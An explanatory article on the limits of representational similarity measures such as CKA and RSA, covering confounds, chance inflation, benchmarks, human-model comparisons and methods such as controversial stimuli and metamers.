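The same images raise CKA between layers within a network, because each layer in the block passes the dominant component on to the next. But they lower CKA between the two networks, because one reacts to blue and the other to white, even if both classify the photographs equally well. The high scores within a network are partly justified, since some layers in a block could be removed with little loss of performance in the 2020 paper.

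The dominant component does not seem to help with classification. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's first component accounted for more than 20% of its variance. The blocks disappeared, accuracy did not fall, and networks from different random starts became more similar to one another.

### Are such shifts rare?

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on the research that uses it, and that some of the shifts they describe may never occur in many applications. They urge the most caution when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained, as with models downloaded from the internet. They advise using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures.

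How common the problem is depends on the model. The blocks appear in networks that are large for the amount of training data, and varying the colours of the training images or starting from a pretrained network weakens them. Some language models routinely have extreme activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work by Timkey and van Schijndel on GPT-2, in which a few units reached values of up to 3,000 and dominated several standard similarity measures. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in the middle layers of models like this one, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share of the variance.

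A CKA score between two models of the first kind could depend almost entirely on one or two components. Researchers can easily check for this before computing a score by looking at how the variance is distributed and whether a few inputs stand out.

### Does any measure win?

Switching to another similarity measure does not necessarily solve the problem. Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 measures in a software package, including at least 12 variants of CKA. Regression, the most common alternative in neuroscience, has a similar weakness. When Braun and colleagues used it to predict one linear network's hidden activity from another's, the result depended more on whether the representations were task-specific or task-agnostic than on whether the networks computed the same function.

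The broadest comparison, the ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, puts 24 measures through six tests, on 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests check whether a measure's scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use models that should differ because of their training, or layers that should differ because of their depth.

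No measure did well in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, and RSA did not stand out in any of them. Jaccard similarity, which researchers seldom use for this purpose, was the best measure for vision. It measures how much the two systems agree on each input's nearest neighbours and ignores larger distances.

The test with planted shortcuts is the most relevant to false matches. It checks whether models from the same group, which depend on the shortcut to the same degree, score as more similar than models from different groups. A result of 1 means that the measure separates the two kinds of pair perfectly. These are the results for one model and dataset of each type:

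| Measure | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (text) | ResNet-18 (images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

CKA and RSA can distinguish models by the features they use, at least for some networks, if the stimuli separate those features. Klabunde and colleagues got perfect results for images when they gave each test image a random shortcut, so the shortcut and the true category varied independently. In the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, RSA failed to distinguish networks that used a pixel from networks that used objects, but the high scores came from images whose pixel matched the category. For BERT, CKA and RSA did poorly even when the stimuli separated the features, and no measure scored above 0.64.

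A perfect result also depends on having groups to compare, so a researcher with only two models can't use it to judge whether their score of 0.8 is high.

In the benchmark, CKA on the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 perfectly separated models according to how many of their training labels were random. The resemblance that Davari and colleagues found for the network that memorised random labels was in the early layers, so it does not mean that CKA generally fails to distinguish learning from memorising.

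The measures were much worse at tracking accuracy. For the three models in the table, the correlation between CKA scores and differences in accuracy ranged from −0.06 to 0.36. The models in that test differ only in their random starting points and training order, so the differences in accuracy may be too small for the measures to detect clearly. Ding and colleagues had found something similar with language models that they proposed as a challenge. Those models varied in how well they handled unusual sentences, and no measure's scores had a rank correlation above 0.25 with those differences.

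Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, made some progress on this challenge by combining several layers of each network before comparing them. Their version of CKA reached correlations of 0.41 and 0.20 on the two parts of the challenge, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for ordinary CKA. On ReSi, it raised the correlation with accuracy differences for BERT from −0.06 to 0.43. But it did worse than ordinary CKA on the ResNets, and Khandait and Gerken say that no measure, including theirs, performs well everywhere.

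Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a good measure. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) scores measures by how well they separate families of models, and finds that those with stricter rules for aligning two representations do this better. But it acknowledges that models from different families sometimes converge on similar representations, and a measure that separated those models would be wrong. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combines measures that capture different aspects of similarity. The combined scores separate brain regions more clearly and group the same region across people, which helps identify a region but does not show which features it encodes.

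## What drives high scores in ordinary models and in comparisons with people

In the earlier experiments, researchers planted the pixels, designed the parity tasks and shifted the points themselves, so they knew what produced each score. When a model is trained in the ordinary way, researchers don't know this in advance. They have to find out, for example by breaking the score into parts, or by changing the training or the inputs and checking whether the score changes.

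### People and an image classifier

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with a network on a task that both can do, which is picking the odd one out of three photographs. The human data were 4.7 million choices about 1,854 kinds of object from THINGS, a public collection of object photographs. The network was VGG-16, the design used in the pixel experiments, trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The comparison had three steps:

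1. Simulate the network's choices. For any three images, compute the dot product between the penultimate-layer activity of each pair. The pair with the largest product belongs together, and the remaining image is the odd one out. The researchers did this for 20 million random triplets.
2. For people and the network separately, find a small set of dimensions that predicts the choices. Every object gets a value of zero or more on each dimension. Most values are zero, so a dimension tends to pick out a recognisable group, such as food or round things.
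3. Rebuild each side's similarity table from its dimensions and correlate the two tables, then compare the dimensions themselves.

The human choices gave 68 dimensions and the network's choices gave 70. Each set of dimensions reproduced more than 80% of the variance in the corresponding similarities. The human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variance in the other.

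Without knowing which dimensions came from people, two members of the laboratory rated each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, meaning that they reflected what an object is or what people know about it. The network's were mainly visual, such as "green" or "stringy", or mixed. According to the 2024 preprint of the same title by Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, this visual bias also appeared in four other networks, though it was smaller in one of them, CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. The raters' labels also agreed well with a test of how accurately word vectors learned from text alone could predict each dimension.

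The score of 0.55 reflects loose matches across many dimensions rather than one large component. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and the match declined gradually from there. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to reach 95% of its similarity to the human table. One human dimension picked out animals. Its closest counterpart in the network also had high values for many animals, but it had very low values for some others and high values for cages, mesh and natural objects. Cages and natural surroundings often appear in photographs of animals, so this could be a confound that nobody planted, although Mahner and colleagues did not test that explanation.

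People and a network can make the same choices even when their underlying dimensions match only loosely. Mahner and colleagues removed the dimensions one at a time and recorded how much each removal changed the predicted choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network, VGG-16, picked the same odd one out because of different dimensions. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed ones mattered most for VGG-16. Standard tools for inspecting networks, such as heat maps and computer-generated images, had not revealed this difference because they made the network's dimensions look coherent and close to human ones. The discrepancies appeared only when the researchers compared the two sets of dimensions image by image.

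The human data in this comparison are similarity judgments, which can draw on everything a person knows about an object. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people use a more visual strategy when they recognise objects. If they do, VGG-16 could be a better model of recognition than of similarity judgments.

### What vision models share with one another

Networks with a visual bias can still have semantic dimensions. In a larger comparison, these were the dimensions that models shared most. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, split the similarity tables of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Raters could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared, of which 80% were semantic or partly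 semantic. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with 42% correct compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

How widely a dimension was shared barely correlated with how much it contributed to its own model's similarity table (median correlation 0.08). RSA and CKA compare whole tables, so they give idiosyncratic dimensions as much weight as common ones. A modest score can therefore hide a set of closely shared semantic dimensions.

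A shared semantic dimension also doesn't establish a shared feature. In this study, raters called a dimension semantic if the images with the highest values seemed to show the same kind of thing, such as animals. A model could group animals by their fur, outline or typical background. Mahner, Roth and colleagues found that differences between object categories accounted for about 78% of the variance in the most shared dimensions, but we would also expect this if different models used different cues to reach the same categories.

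Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how widely shared its dimensions were. In 2022, *Human alignment of neural network representations* similarly reported that size and network design had essentially no effect on agreement with human judgments, while the training data and training objective had a much larger effect.

### Eight broad classes

The training objective can be remarkably crude and still produce a high score. Standard ImageNet training teaches a network to distinguish 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, replaced these with between 2 and 64 broad classes, which they made as follows:

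1. Run all 1.26 million images through a network that someone has already trained, such as CLIP, and find the principal components of its activity.
2. Split the images into two halves at the median of the first component. Split them again at the median of the second, and so on. Three splits give eight classes.
3. Train a new network from scratch to predict only these classes.

They compared each new network with one of the same design trained on the original 1,000 classes. They measured similarity using RSA with Spearman correlation and chose the best layer using a separate set of images. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in similarity to macaque IT cortex and to the human ventral visual stream, the pathway that supports object recognition.

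On human similarity judgments from the THINGS odd-one-out data, the eight-class network scored higher than the 1,000-class network and every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a large model trained without labels. Coarse training on 10,000 images, about 1% of the training set, also beat 1,000-class training on all of it. The advantage over 1,000-class training held for three more modern network designs.

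Not every set of broad classes leads to high similarity scores. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixels, the trained networks were less similar to high-level visual cortex than an untrained network was. They also defined eight classes by hand, combining three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these eight classes matched the 1,000-class network on the brain data and beat it on the human judgments, but scored slightly lower than networks trained on the classes derived from CLIP.

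A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information, but that understates the supervision. Mehta and Bonner note that the number of bits limits the information in the label but not the knowledge used to divide up the images. CLIP learned from an enormous number of captions, and the first three components of its activity summarise part of what it learned. The handmade classes also rely on human knowledge about objects.

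How can a network that learned so few distinctions match people better than one that learned many? Part of the answer may be that it separates the right broad groups more sharply. Suppose that broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, account for a share h of the variance in the distances between objects for people, and a share m for a network, and that everything else in the two sets of distances is unrelated. The correlation between them is then

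r = √(h · m)

If h is 0.5, a network with m = 0.2 scores 0.32 and one with m = 0.8 scores 0.63. The second network scores twice as high because it exaggerates the groups, even though its finer distinctions are no more human than the first network's. (These values are only for illustration.)

Mehta and Bonner's plots and regression results both fit this account. In the plots, people and the coarsely trained networks separate animals, food and vehicles clearly, while the 1,000-class network spreads them more diffusely. Regression can reweight any network feature when predicting the brain data, so a network gains little from already emphasising the right ones. By this measure, the coarsely trained networks only approached the 1,000-class network at eight classes and matched it at 32. However, keeping just the largest components of the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the coarse networks'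 scores, so coarse training must do more than discard detail.

They also report that the eight-class network was closer to human judgments for 82% of the individual objects. The score for each object uses its distances to all the others, so a higher score need not reflect finer distinctions. A gorilla's score would rise if the network placed it further from every engine and vegetable, even if the network confused it with a bear. The odd-one-out task also emphasizes broad distinctions, since three objects drawn at random from 1,854 usually differ in obvious ways.

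Mehta and Bonner are more positive, arguing that brain-like representations may require far simpler training objectives than researchers had supposed, and that coarse training could make AI systems' perception more human. They point out that infants distinguish broad categories early and that high-level visual cortex is organised around these categories. They suggest that broad categories could be a scaffold for finer learning, since people learn to recognise many more than a handful of categories.

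The two readings are compatible. Broad groups may be the main structure in human similarity judgments, in which case the coarse networks capture something true about people. But if an eight-class network can score highly, a high score is weak evidence that a model shares people's more specific concepts. The result also fits poorly with the view of Yamins and Nayebi that harder tasks push networks towards the same solution, because here an easier task brought networks closer to people.

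### Language models and the problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that, on most of their material, language models' representations were more similar for problems the models tended to get wrong than for problems they could solve. The opposite would hold if similar representations reflected a shared grasp of a problem. They tested 16 models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and commonsense completion. They computed linear CKA on the activity at the last input token and sorted the problems by how many of the 14 smaller models answered correctly.

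| Comparison | Mean CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Hard problems (0 to 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (10 to 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Both models in a pair wrong | 0.959 |
| Both models in a pair correct | 0.897 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |

The "decision" is the layer at which a simple classifier can first predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The gap between hard and easy problems stayed about the same when Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Pairs of models that gave different answers also scored higher (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

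Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic, unlike other subjects, permits few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They acknowledge forming this explanation after seeing the result.

Some of the overall gap of 0.067 may come from the mixture of subjects in each group, since a maths problem and an unfinished sentence differ in ways that would show up in any language model's representations. Hard problems scored higher by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for commonsense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. The plain average of these four gaps is 0.02.

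Usama and Chang conclude that the models share a way of processing their input but not a way of reasoning about it. The high scores support the claim about processing. In a separate comparison across all 800 problems, pairs of untrained models averaged 0.864 and pairs of trained models averaged 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' common design and the inputs. Hermann and Lampinen had also found high scores between untrained image networks.

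The evidence that the models reason differently is weaker because it relies on low similarity scores. Two networks can compute the same function with different geometries, as the XOR circuits did, so a CKA of 0.274 in the later layers does not establish a difference in reasoning. One of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also has extreme activations that could move the scores in either direction.

Usama and Chang also looked for shared information about correctness. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would be right. It could predict the same for other models with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that the classifier used changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set. They take this to mean that the models share information that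 they don't use. But a model can answer a question without knowing whether it will be right. The directions that carry the content of the problem may also be shared, and this test didn't delete them.

Usama and Chang propose that hard problems raise the score because the models' attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the current one, spreads more evenly on them. Each model then averages over the input in much the same way. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in size. They did not test whether manipulating attention changes CKA.

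### Shared words or shared meaning

Two language models could place sentences in a similar arrangement because both encode what the sentences mean or merely because both register which words they contain. In ordinary text the two go together, since sentences about bicycles contain the word "bicycle". Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, drivers, and limits of representational alignment across large language models*, separated them with a method that they call counterfactual RSA. It works like this:

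1. Give model A a set of ordinary sentences and compute the distance between every two, as in standard RSA.
2. Give model B the same sentences along with an altered version of each. Compute the distance from each original sentence to the altered version of every other sentence.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances, and compare the result with the ordinary RSA score. A large drop means that the agreement depended on whatever the alteration changed.

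Wu and Khosla applied this to 16 models, from older ones like GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Three kinds of alteration changed the meaning but barely lowered the score. One swapped who did what to whom, so that a doctor advised a president instead of the other way round. Another rearranged the grammar of embedded clauses, and a third reversed the order of two sentences in a story. Wu and Khosla conclude that on such inputs, agreement between models comes largely from shared words.

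Changes to logic had a much larger effect. Changes such as replacing a sentence about nobody riding a bicycle with one about a person riding it cut the average score from 0.43 to 0.18. A negation also changes a word or two, but the drop was smallest in the first layer, where individual words should have the most influence, and grew through the middle of the network. This suggests that the models partly agree on how negation changes a sentence.

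The small drops do not mean that the models fail to encode who did what. Swapping the doctor and the president moves a sentence only slightly compared with its distance from the other sentences in the set, which are about different people and events. A model could encode the roles perfectly, and use them to answer questions, even if they accounted for very little of the variance, as with the hard feature in the parity networks.

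Another experiment shows that words alone do not account for all the agreement. Wu and Khosla gave one model intact sentences and the other a changed version:

| Second model's input | RSA |
| --- | --- |
| The same sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words in scrambled order | 0.22 |
| A shuffled list of the content words | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing changes the words but barely lowers the score, whereas scrambling the original words halves it. Some of that drop may have less to do with meaning than with how a model processes text that isn't a sentence. Swapping two nouns, which leaves a normal sentence, barely changed the score.

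Another test gave both models the same unusual input. Ordinary sentences produced the highest agreement, and sentences with one word replaced by an invented one gave about 0.48. Lists of real words gave 0.38, grammatical sentences filled with invented words gave 0.34, and lists of invented words gave 0.31. The lists of invented words have neither meaning nor grammar, but both models still tended to represent the same lists as similar, perhaps because of properties such as spelling and length. An RSA score of 0.3 between two language models is therefore no evidence of shared concepts.

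Within groups of sentences that express the same thing in different ways, the average RSA between models was 0.50, about the same as for sentences with different meanings (0.48). Since the meaning hardly varies within a group, the similarity must come from how the models represent differences in wording and grammar.

The models also agreed more about the broad arrangement of the sentences than about details. RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from web text, but fell to about 0.10 when Wu and Khosla restricted it to close neighbours, defined as the nearest 0.5% of the set for each sentence. Part of this fall comes from the method, which keeps a pair if the sentences are close in either model. It therefore includes many pairs that are close in only one model, which lowers the correlation. But a second version, which weights each pair by its closeness in both models, gave the same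 pattern.

### Scores between unrelated representations

Some of the similarity measured between large models may arise by chance rather than from the inputs or the features. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high between unrelated representations, and that this chance score rises with model size. The paper re-examines evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable.

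The effect of width, the number of units in a layer, follows from the formula for CKA. Fill two tables with independent random numbers, using n inputs and d units for each system. No unit in one system has any real relation to a unit in the other, but over a limited number of inputs their covariance is never exactly zero. If each unit has variance 1, the squared covariance of a pair averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² pairs, so the numerator of CKA averages d²/(n − 1) when it ought to be 0. Dividing by the denominator gives a score of about

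d / (d + n − 1)

For 1,024 inputs, the number that Gröger and colleagues used in their main experiment, the chance scores are:

| Units in each layer | CKA between unrelated representations |
| --- | --- |
| 192 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 |

This assumes that the variance is spread evenly over the units. In real networks it isn't, so the effective number of dimensions D, introduced earlier with the shifted points, replaces d. If D is 25, the chance score for 1,024 inputs is only 0.02. The size of the problem therefore varies between networks.

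It also depends heavily on the number of inputs. Usama and Chang's study had only 201 hard problems, for which the formula gives 0.11 if D is 25 and 0.91 if D is 2,048. Their score of 0.897 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing D. The comparison between hard and easy problems is safer because the groups were of similar size. The models also shared more nearest neighbours on the hard problems (64.5%, compared with 58.4% on the easy ones), and chance would produce an overlap of only about 2.5%.

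Depth also inflates scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing more pairs of layers raises the highest score expected by chance, and deeper models have more pairs. The project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example with 128 inputs in which width alone produces a chance CKA of 0.669 and the search over layers raises it to 0.825.

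Width affects RSA less than CKA, although the project page lists RSA among the affected measures. CKA's chance score comes from the diagonal of the similarity tables, where each input is compared with itself. RSA leaves out the diagonal and correlates the remaining distances, and that correlation averages exactly zero when the inputs of one system are randomly shuffled. Searching over layers inflates RSA as it does any other score.

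### The correction by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance produces in the particular models being compared:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly matched, so that each photograph in one system corresponds to its own caption in the other.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one system, so that photographs correspond to random captions, and compute the score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
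3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. If the original score s is above the threshold, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report 0.

Shuffling preserves the geometry of each system and destroys only the correspondence between them. The shuffled scores therefore include any inflation caused by the width of these layers and the number of inputs. A raw CKA of 0.6 is rescaled to 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but to 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, while a perfect score stays at 1.

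When the reported score is the highest over all layers, the correction has to account for the search across layers. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to every layer, take the highest resulting score, and set the threshold from those maxima. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest corrected score would leave some of the inflation.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. As earlier work had reported, raw CKA rose with the language model's capability (correlation 0.86). After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the plots showed no systematic increase with model size. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The corrected CKA scores were still above zero, so the models share some global structure, but little evidence remains that they share more of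 it as they improve.

Agreement on nearest neighbours had a correlation with capability of about 0.85 both before and after the correction. This measure finds the ten closest inputs to each input in both models and counts how many are the same. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours, whatever their width, so there is little inflation to remove. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between the two kinds of measure with video models. They propose that networks converge on which things are close to each other, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

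Wu and Khosla found strong agreement overall and weak agreement among neighbours. This may seem to contradict the result above, but they point out that they were studying a different question. Gröger and colleagues tested whether agreement between vision and language models grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla compared the broad and the fine arrangement within pairs of language models. The measures also differ, because counting shared neighbours ignores how far away they are, whereas RSA on nearby pairs depends on the order of the distances. Gröger and colleagues also found that models did not agree on distances between nearby inputs, which is consistent with the weak agreement among neighbours that Wu and Khosla found.

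### Why shuffling leaves confounds in place

The correction removes the similarity expected between two unrelated systems. It does not remove similarity caused by a second-order confound, because the confound is a real relationship between two features in the stimuli. For example, the shape and colour detectors had a CKA of 0.81 on the earlier set of 40 items. Shuffling the items gives a threshold of 0.09 and a corrected score of 0.79, so almost all of the false match remains.

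The same applies to the planted cues that reproduced the geometry of macaque and human cortex. The positions of the patches did correspond to the distances between brain responses, and shuffling the images would have destroyed that correspondence, so the match would have passed the test. According to the project page, calibration does not correct for the choice of test inputs, which is the source of these confounds.

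Switching to nearest neighbours does not avoid the problem. A model that uses fur and one that uses outlines can both place a photograph of a dog closest to photographs of other dogs. Their neighbours would then overlap far more than expected by chance, and correcting for chance would barely reduce the overlap.

Gröger and colleagues recommend a restricted shuffle for inputs that come in clusters, because full shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the groups are known, researchers could swap dogs only with dogs and ships only with ships. The shuffled scores would then keep whatever agreement comes from the categories, and only agreement within categories could raise a score above the threshold. This would show how much of a score between two vision models, or between a model and a person, goes beyond separating the obvious groups. However, two features that vary together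 among the dogs would still produce a false match.

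## Tests that can tell shared features from matching geometry

To tell whether a system recognises dogs by their fur or their outline, researchers need different images, a more detailed comparison than a single score gives, or a way to change the system and observe the effect. Much of this work concerns shape and texture.

### Images that separate shape from texture

Decorrelated stimuli, in which the candidate features vary independently like the crossed shapes and colours in the earlier example, are the simplest remedy for a second-order confound. Photographs rarely offer such combinations, so experimenters make them. In the most widely used set, by Geirhos and colleagues, software paints the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as elephant skin onto an airplane. The experimenters then count the answers that match the shape (n_s) and those that match the texture (n_t):

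shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults score about 0.96 and networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. Such results are the main support for the view that networks lean towards texture.

This kind of test uses answers instead of distances, so experimenters cannot mistake a feature's share of the variance for its importance. But it rules out a false match only between features they thought to separate, and only if the images separate those features cleanly.

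The painted images may not do so. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the painting often makes one of the two objects unrecognisable, even to people. The shape-bias ratio doesn't show this, because a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores 0.8, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 cleaner images that present shape and texture separately, and checked with 88 people that both were recognisable. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the older images but 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 is neutral.

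Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, remove one feature at a time instead of making cues compete. They showed 20 people and a range of networks the same photographs in several versions. One version smoothed the texture away. Another cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroyed the overall outline. A third used a 6-by-6 grid, which also broke up parts such as ears and wheels. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without the outline, but only 28% when the parts were broken up, compared with 76% for people. The network therefore seems to depend more on the shapes of parts than on texture, and to depend on those shapes far more than people do, although some of the drop could come from the unnatural edges that shuffling creates. With modern training, the same network kept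 62% of its accuracy when the parts were broken up.

Another approach holds texture constant. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model that ignores how the patches are arranged cannot tell the two pictures apart. The score is the share of pairs in which a model names both objects correctly, and guessing among the nine categories gives about 1%.

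The best of the 86 models came close to human performance. Two vision transformers of the same size, with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams. The lower-scoring one was trained on category labels, and the higher-scoring one, SigLIP, was trained to match images with captions. Training on images with painted-on textures greatly increased shape bias in the older test but hardly improved the anagram score.

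Many recent vision models therefore use shape. DINOv2, trained without labels, was among the best on the anagrams, and both it and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, relied more on shape on Kim and colleagues' images. The training method still matters. In a small-scale experiment, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks relied mainly on texture. Adding guidance from language shifted them towards shape.

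Shapes hidden in scenes were harder to find. Lu and colleagues tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, on abstract shapes formed by the elements of a scene. The models found between 12% and 21% of the shapes. A ResNet-50 found 36% after training on images that gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, as a child's vision does.

A high anagram score shows that a model uses the arrangement of parts, as people do, but people may rely on different aspects of it.

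### Images on which models disagree

Decorrelated images require a list of candidate features. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, do without one by generating images that two models classify differently. People then judge the images. They cannot agree with both models, so every image provides evidence against at least one. For handwritten digits, the procedure is:

1. Choose two models, A and B, and two digits, such as 3 and 7.
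2. Start from an image of random noise and compute how controversial it is:

   c = min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

Here p_A(3) is model A's probability that the image contains a 3. The value of c is high only if A detects a 3 and no 7 while B detects a 7 and no 3.
3. Adjust the pixels step by step to raise c, and keep the image if c reaches 0.75.
4. Ask people how likely it is that the image contains each digit, and correlate their ratings with each model's probabilities.

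Golan and colleagues compared nine models this way, using 720 controversial images, 100 ordinary digits and 30 participants. When the two models being compared were both standard classifiers, people usually saw no digit, which counts against both models. The model that best predicted people's ratings overall had learned what images of each digit look like, not just how to tell the digits apart. On the ordinary digits, however, the standard classifiers predicted the ratings better. A second experiment, with seven models, small photographs and 60 people, also found that the best model depended on the type of image. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

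Controversial images can expose a false match between models that agree on every natural image. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife. But a controversial image shows only that two models differ, and the experimenter still has to work out which feature is responsible. The method may also miss a flaw that all the models share. It can exaggerate differences too, since two models may use the same features on photographs and diverge only on patterns that neither would normally encounter.

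Researchers have since extended the method to language and to brain recordings. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues generated pairs of sentences that two language models rank in opposite order of likelihood. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares standard hearing models with adversarially trained ones, which learn from examples altered to cause errors. The two kinds predicted fMRI responses to natural sounds almost equally well, so the researchers developed a way to synthesise sounds for which the two kinds' predictions differ across a whole sensory system.

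### Metamers

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. Two mixtures of wavelengths can look like exactly the same colour, for instance, because human colour vision relies on only three types of sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks and showed them to people:

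1. Record the activity that a photograph produces in one layer of a network.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the noise produces nearly the same activity in that layer. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same label.
3. Ask people which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

In RSA terms, the distance between the photograph and its metamer is close to zero in that layer. If people see a dog in one and static in the other, that distance is large for them. The test therefore checks one entry of the dissimilarity matrix, for a pair of images that no ordinary stimulus set would contain.

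Feather and colleagues tested ten standard image networks. People recognised metamers from the early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance for those from the last layers. Three of the ten networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so a network can match the brain well on such a benchmark and still differ greatly from people in what it ignores. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech-recognition networks.

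Training networks on images with painted-on textures made them rely more on shape, but did not make their metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training did, though people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images.

A network that had learned to rely on a planted pixel would probably fail this test, since noise with a pixel in the right place might be enough to reproduce its activity. A model that ignores only what people ignore will pass, but a model that passes may still not fully match people, because it could also respond to details that make no difference to them. A network could also fail even though it uses outlines in every real photograph, because certain patterns of noise might activate its outline detector.

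In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) search for human metamers more directly. They alter a photograph along directions taken from a network's activity and adjust the size of each change according to whether the participant can see it. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to those based on its late layers. This approach measures what people themselves overlook, but only along directions taken from the network.

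### Subtracting a known confound

If researchers can measure a confound, they can try to remove it statistically. Shuffling corrects for similarity expected by chance, whereas *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* corrects for similarity already present in the inputs. Let K be a system's similarity table and K₀ the table of similarities between the raw images. The method finds the multiple of K₀ that best fits K and keeps the remainder:

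dK = K − αK₀

It does this for both systems and computes RSA or CKA on the remainders. CKA needs an extra step to turn each remainder into a valid similarity table. On the 20 photographs described earlier, raw CKA was 0.99 for the two random networks and 0.95 for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair. The correction reversed this incorrect ranking.

A larger test used 50 pairs of networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and 50 random pairs. Averaged across layers, the share of trained pairs that scored clearly above the random ones rose from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the deepest layers, none of the measures separated the trained pairs from the random ones.

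The correction assumes that input similarity adds linearly to each system's table. More importantly, it removes only the similarity recorded in K₀. Two photographs of dogs can have similar fur and similar outlines but very different pixels, so subtracting pixel similarity would leave much of the false match between a fur-based and an outline-based network. Removing the effect of texture would require a table of texture similarities.

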